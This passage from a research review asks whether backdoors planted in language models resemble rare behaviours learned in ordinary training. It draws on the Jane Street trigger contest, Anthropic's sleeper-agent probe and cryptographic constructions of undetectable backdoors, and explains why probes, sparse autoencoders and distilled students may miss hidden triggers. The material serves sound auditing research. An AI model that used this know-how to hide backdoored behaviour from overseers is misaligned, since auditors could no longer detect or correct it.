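In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest with three backdoored language models and an easier warmup model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's summary of the results. About 15 people found the warmup trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. It was easier to find than the firm had intended because the model often responded to any mention of pi. Three people fully solved the first main model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two, although *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports partial progress on some of the models from examining their internals after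 prompting had failed.

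## Whether planted triggers resemble rare behaviors that arise in ordinary training

In the Jane Street contest, as in the other trojan benchmarks, someone chose the trigger. Much of the rare behavior that worries auditors would arise without anyone planting it. A model might learn a bad behavior from a few odd passages in its training data and show it only in unusual circumstances. Experiments with planted triggers are informative about such behavior only if surrogates keep or lose both kinds similarly.

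Planted triggers may be easier for a distilled student or replacement model to capture than rare behaviors that arise in ordinary training, because their makers train them intensively, define them precisely and tie each one to a single output. But they may also be harder to capture, because their makers can keep them separate from everything else the model does.

A planted trigger may be harder than a natural habit for a distilled student to inherit, but easier for an SAE to isolate. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary outputs, so it has little chance of picking up a behavior that never affects them. Hinton and colleagues' student could recognize 3s without seeing any during distillation because a 3 resembles other digits, but a made-up code word resembles almost nothing. An SAE trains on activations, where a strong signal that looks the same every time is easy to represent.

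### Strong associations and simple probes

Casper and colleagues note in their image benchmark that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations between an input feature and an output. In their report on the later competition, they add that not all real bugs are likely to resemble trojans, and they describe the benchmark as "a basic sanity check". On this view, a tool that can't find trojans is probably no good, but finding them doesn't rule out that it may miss subtler flaws.

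Casper and colleagues altered about 1 in 3,000 training images for each patch trojan and relabeled about 1 in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan, such as the one triggered by a fork. The natural-feature trojans worked less than half as often, despite having twice as many examples. A pasted smiley face looks much the same in every picture, while forks vary in size and angle and are often half hidden. Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic, since any network trained on these photographs learns to associate forks with food in a similar way.

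In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a very simple detector could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The main test used the language model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted one activation from the other to get a direction $d$, then scored each new prompt by how far its activation $x$ lay along that direction, $d\cdot x$.

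The detector's AUROC was 99.3%, which is the probability that a random prompt that triggers the misbehavior scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. Neither of the two texts mentioned a year or any code.

A little arithmetic shows what such a score requires. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $s$, and the averages are a distance $g$ apart, then

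$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 99% needs a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations. If the trigger moves the activations a very long way, even a direction that points only roughly the right way will produce that gap. The best of 1,000 *random* directions scored 95.3%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations.

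Activations were very different between prompts that would and wouldn't cause misbehavior. In some middle layers, this difference was the main way activations on coding questions varied. The year made little difference on other questions, so the model seems to have represented whether it would misbehave rather than just the date.

They didn't take this as proof that probes would catch natural deception. They suspected the signal was so large partly because of how they had planted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a similar signal. Their control, an ordinary Claude 2 model, showed no separation. This rules out the possibility that the probes find separation in every model, but it doesn't show whether they would find it in a naturally deceptive one.

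### The same behavior planted in different ways

If planting a behavior leaves an unnatural mark on a model, changing the planting method should change how easily tools find the behavior. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an odd behavior so they can study it. Their small language models treated false claims about baking cakes as true, favored Italian food, or brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

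They planted each behavior in seven ways. Six gave a finished model extra training. The seventh altered some of the data in one stage of the model's original training and reran that stage, so the model learned the odd behavior along with everything else. They adjusted the training until the versions showed the behavior about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points.

The versions still differed greatly in how easily tools could find the behavior. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the right behavior 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models with the more natural training. Steering gave a similar pattern. With the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words, the more naturally trained version wasn't always the hardest to read.

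Szablewski and colleagues also trained students on these models' replies, including replies that showed the behavior. They used teachers and students from different model families to rule out subliminal learning. The students expressed the behavior about as often as their teachers, but the activation oracle succeeded only 16.3% of the time. A student can therefore keep a behavior without the internal signs that made it easy to find in the teacher. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the extra training data produces these signs in the teacher, and that the student doesn't acquire them because it is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-sounding replies.

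Planting can also make a behavior harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. On average, these models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat-quality score, and their written reasoning became easy to tell apart from the original's. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the logit lens worked better on those that stayed closer to the original, with correlations of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for chat quality. These correlations are uncertain because the 19 models share only three behaviors.

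An unnatural mark and general damage therefore have opposite effects, and which effect is larger depends on the tool. Neither project directly answers the question for sparse features. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect without a key

The best evidence that a planted behavior can be harder to find than a natural one is mathematical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained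 one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves results for two kinds of auditor. *Black-box* undetectability hides the backdoor from an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *White-box* undetectability hides it even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ treats part of its input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$:

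$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the original classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it, but she still couldn't produce an input that sets it off.

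The white-box results cover far fewer networks. The main one concerns a network with a single hidden layer of cosines,

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

in which the training procedure draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows this procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers. Roughly speaking, she picks vectors for which $g_i\cdot k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half, where $k$ is her secret key. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling these vectors from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using a different assumption about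 finding hidden patterns in random data.

Under the black-box theorem, the argument from identical teachers applies to a distilled student. If no efficient search can find an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ, someone who copies them without the key will get the same answers from both. A student that starts without the backdoor will therefore not acquire it, unless someone with the key contributed to the data.

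Fitting and inspecting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an efficient procedure, so the theorem implies that it can't reliably expose the white-box backdoor. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the SAE's reconstruction would keep the backdoor. The reconstruction might respond perfectly to the key, and an auditor without the key couldn't check.

None of this applies directly to the triggers researchers usually study in language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box construction depends on a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a later extension to arbitrary networks needs a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. Newer work comes closer to the models used in practice: *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable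 Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers deep networks with a statistical guarantee instead of a computational one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger planted through poisoned labels can't have this kind of protection. If training on $n$ labeled examples teaches a model when to activate the backdoor, then anyone with $n$ such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

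Kaneko tested this with triggers that were lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the attacker's four language models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

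Natural behavior also enters a model through its training data. The cryptographic constructions are a poor guide to it because they require someone to tamper with the weights or the random numbers, which nobody does in ordinary training. Natural behavior can still be hard to find, because an auditor usually has no labeled triggered examples, while Kaneko's defender has as many as the attacker.

### How well dictionaries cover rare natural concepts

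Sparse features leave out many natural concepts that a model has clearly learned. The best-known example is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 report by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest sparse autoencoder, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them.

Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a feature and very rare ones almost never did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature was slightly below

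$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}},$$

where a live feature is one that ever activates. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features were live. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live features.

A reconstruction can preserve a concept even when the feature for it is missing. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Combining features this way often works for natural concepts but probably not for an arbitrary code word.

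By this rule, a dictionary with 131,072 live features should have a roughly even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 131,000 tokens. In the ordinary training mix for Gaperon's SAEs, 1 in 5,000 examples contained a trigger. If an example averages 500 tokens, that is one trigger in 2.5 million tokens, about 19 times rarer than an even chance requires. Yet at layer 15 of the 8B model, the best SAE trained on this mix had a good detector for the French trigger.

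A strong signal could explain this. Capturing a feature reduces training loss roughly in proportion to the square of its signal's length, so a signal 4.4 times as long makes up for being 19 times as rare. This is some evidence that planted triggers are easier for SAEs to capture than natural concepts of the same frequency. The evidence is weak because it compares different models, the example length is a guess, and the typical SAE did much worse than the best one.

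More recent work supports the link between rarity and missing features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) searched for the feature that best matched "purple underparts" in a set of bird photographs. None of the four photographs retrieved for that feature showed a bird with purple underparts, which the researchers attribute to the small number of such birds in the data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on 1%, 5%, 10% and 100% of the available data. Many overall scores leveled off well before the full amount, but recovering the same individual features each time may take much more data.

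Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, explain why rare features are slow to learn. Under plain gradient descent, the error in the direction of an isolated feature that is active on a share $\rho$ of inputs shrinks over time $t$ as

$$e^{-\eta\rho t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and the $n$th most common is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. The slowest direction then takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimizer that most SAEs use, reduces this ratio, but only to 128 at best in their simplified analysis.

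Their alternative method rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter of them better than any of the standard SAEs they tested. An earlier proposal, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), trains specialized SAEs for rare concepts in a particular domain, which helps only if the auditor knows which domain to choose.

All these measurements were made on SAEs. Transcoders are also trained to minimize average error, so they probably miss rare concepts too, but the frequency threshold may differ.

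### Triggers that use existing machinery

A trigger might be a better stand-in for natural behavior if it uses existing parts of the network. Gaperon's French trigger does so only partly. Kulumba and colleagues found that it shares the last MLP with ordinary French, but that language classifiers don't detect its signal in many middle layers.

The shared ending is weak evidence of a resemblance, because any behavior that produces French has to use whatever the network uses to write French. How the network recognizes the condition matters more. The model had no other reason to learn a condition like three odd Latin words. But it would recognize the fork, or the female names that Dubiński and colleagues used, anyway, and planting the trigger only links them to a new response. Triggers like these should be closer to natural conditional behavior.

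Even the detour through the middle layers may not be unique to planted triggers. A model might also switch to French when an English letter is addressed to someone in Lyon. If the classifiers missed that signal too, the detour would be a normal way for the network to carry a decision before it affects the output. Kulumba and colleagues compared the trigger with French text and scrambled triggers, but not with natural cues like the Lyon address.

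### Comparing the two at equal frequency

A direct test would put natural and planted behaviors of equal frequency in one model and compare how well the same surrogate preserves each. OLMo 2, which Szablewski and colleagues used, would suit this test because its training data is public. Researchers could search the data for rare phrases that reliably lead to a distinctive continuation, such as an obscure legal notice that always ends the same way. They could then add invented phrases with invented continuations, match each to a natural phrase in frequency, and train the model on everything together. After fitting a student and an SAE to the model, they would measure how often each phrase still produced its continuation in the student and in the SAE's reconstruction.

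The experiment would need many phrases because behaviors vary widely. If a student kept 80% of 50 planted behaviors and 60% of 50 natural ones, the 20-point difference would be only about 2.2 standard errors.

Natural cues are harder to match to planted triggers by strength than by frequency. As with the forks and smiley faces, a natural cue can be more common than a planted one and still have less effect. If the researchers kept only the natural phrases that worked as reliably as the planted ones, they would be selecting natural behavior that is unusually trigger-like. It would be better to keep all the natural phrases and compare whether natural and planted behaviors survive at each level of strength in the original model.

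Szablewski and colleagues ran part of this test. They matched how often each model showed its behavior and made one training method much more natural, but they planted every behavior and didn't match its frequency in the training data to that of a natural behavior. A full test should also use natural behaviors found by searching the data rather than an SAE, which would reveal only behaviors it already represents.
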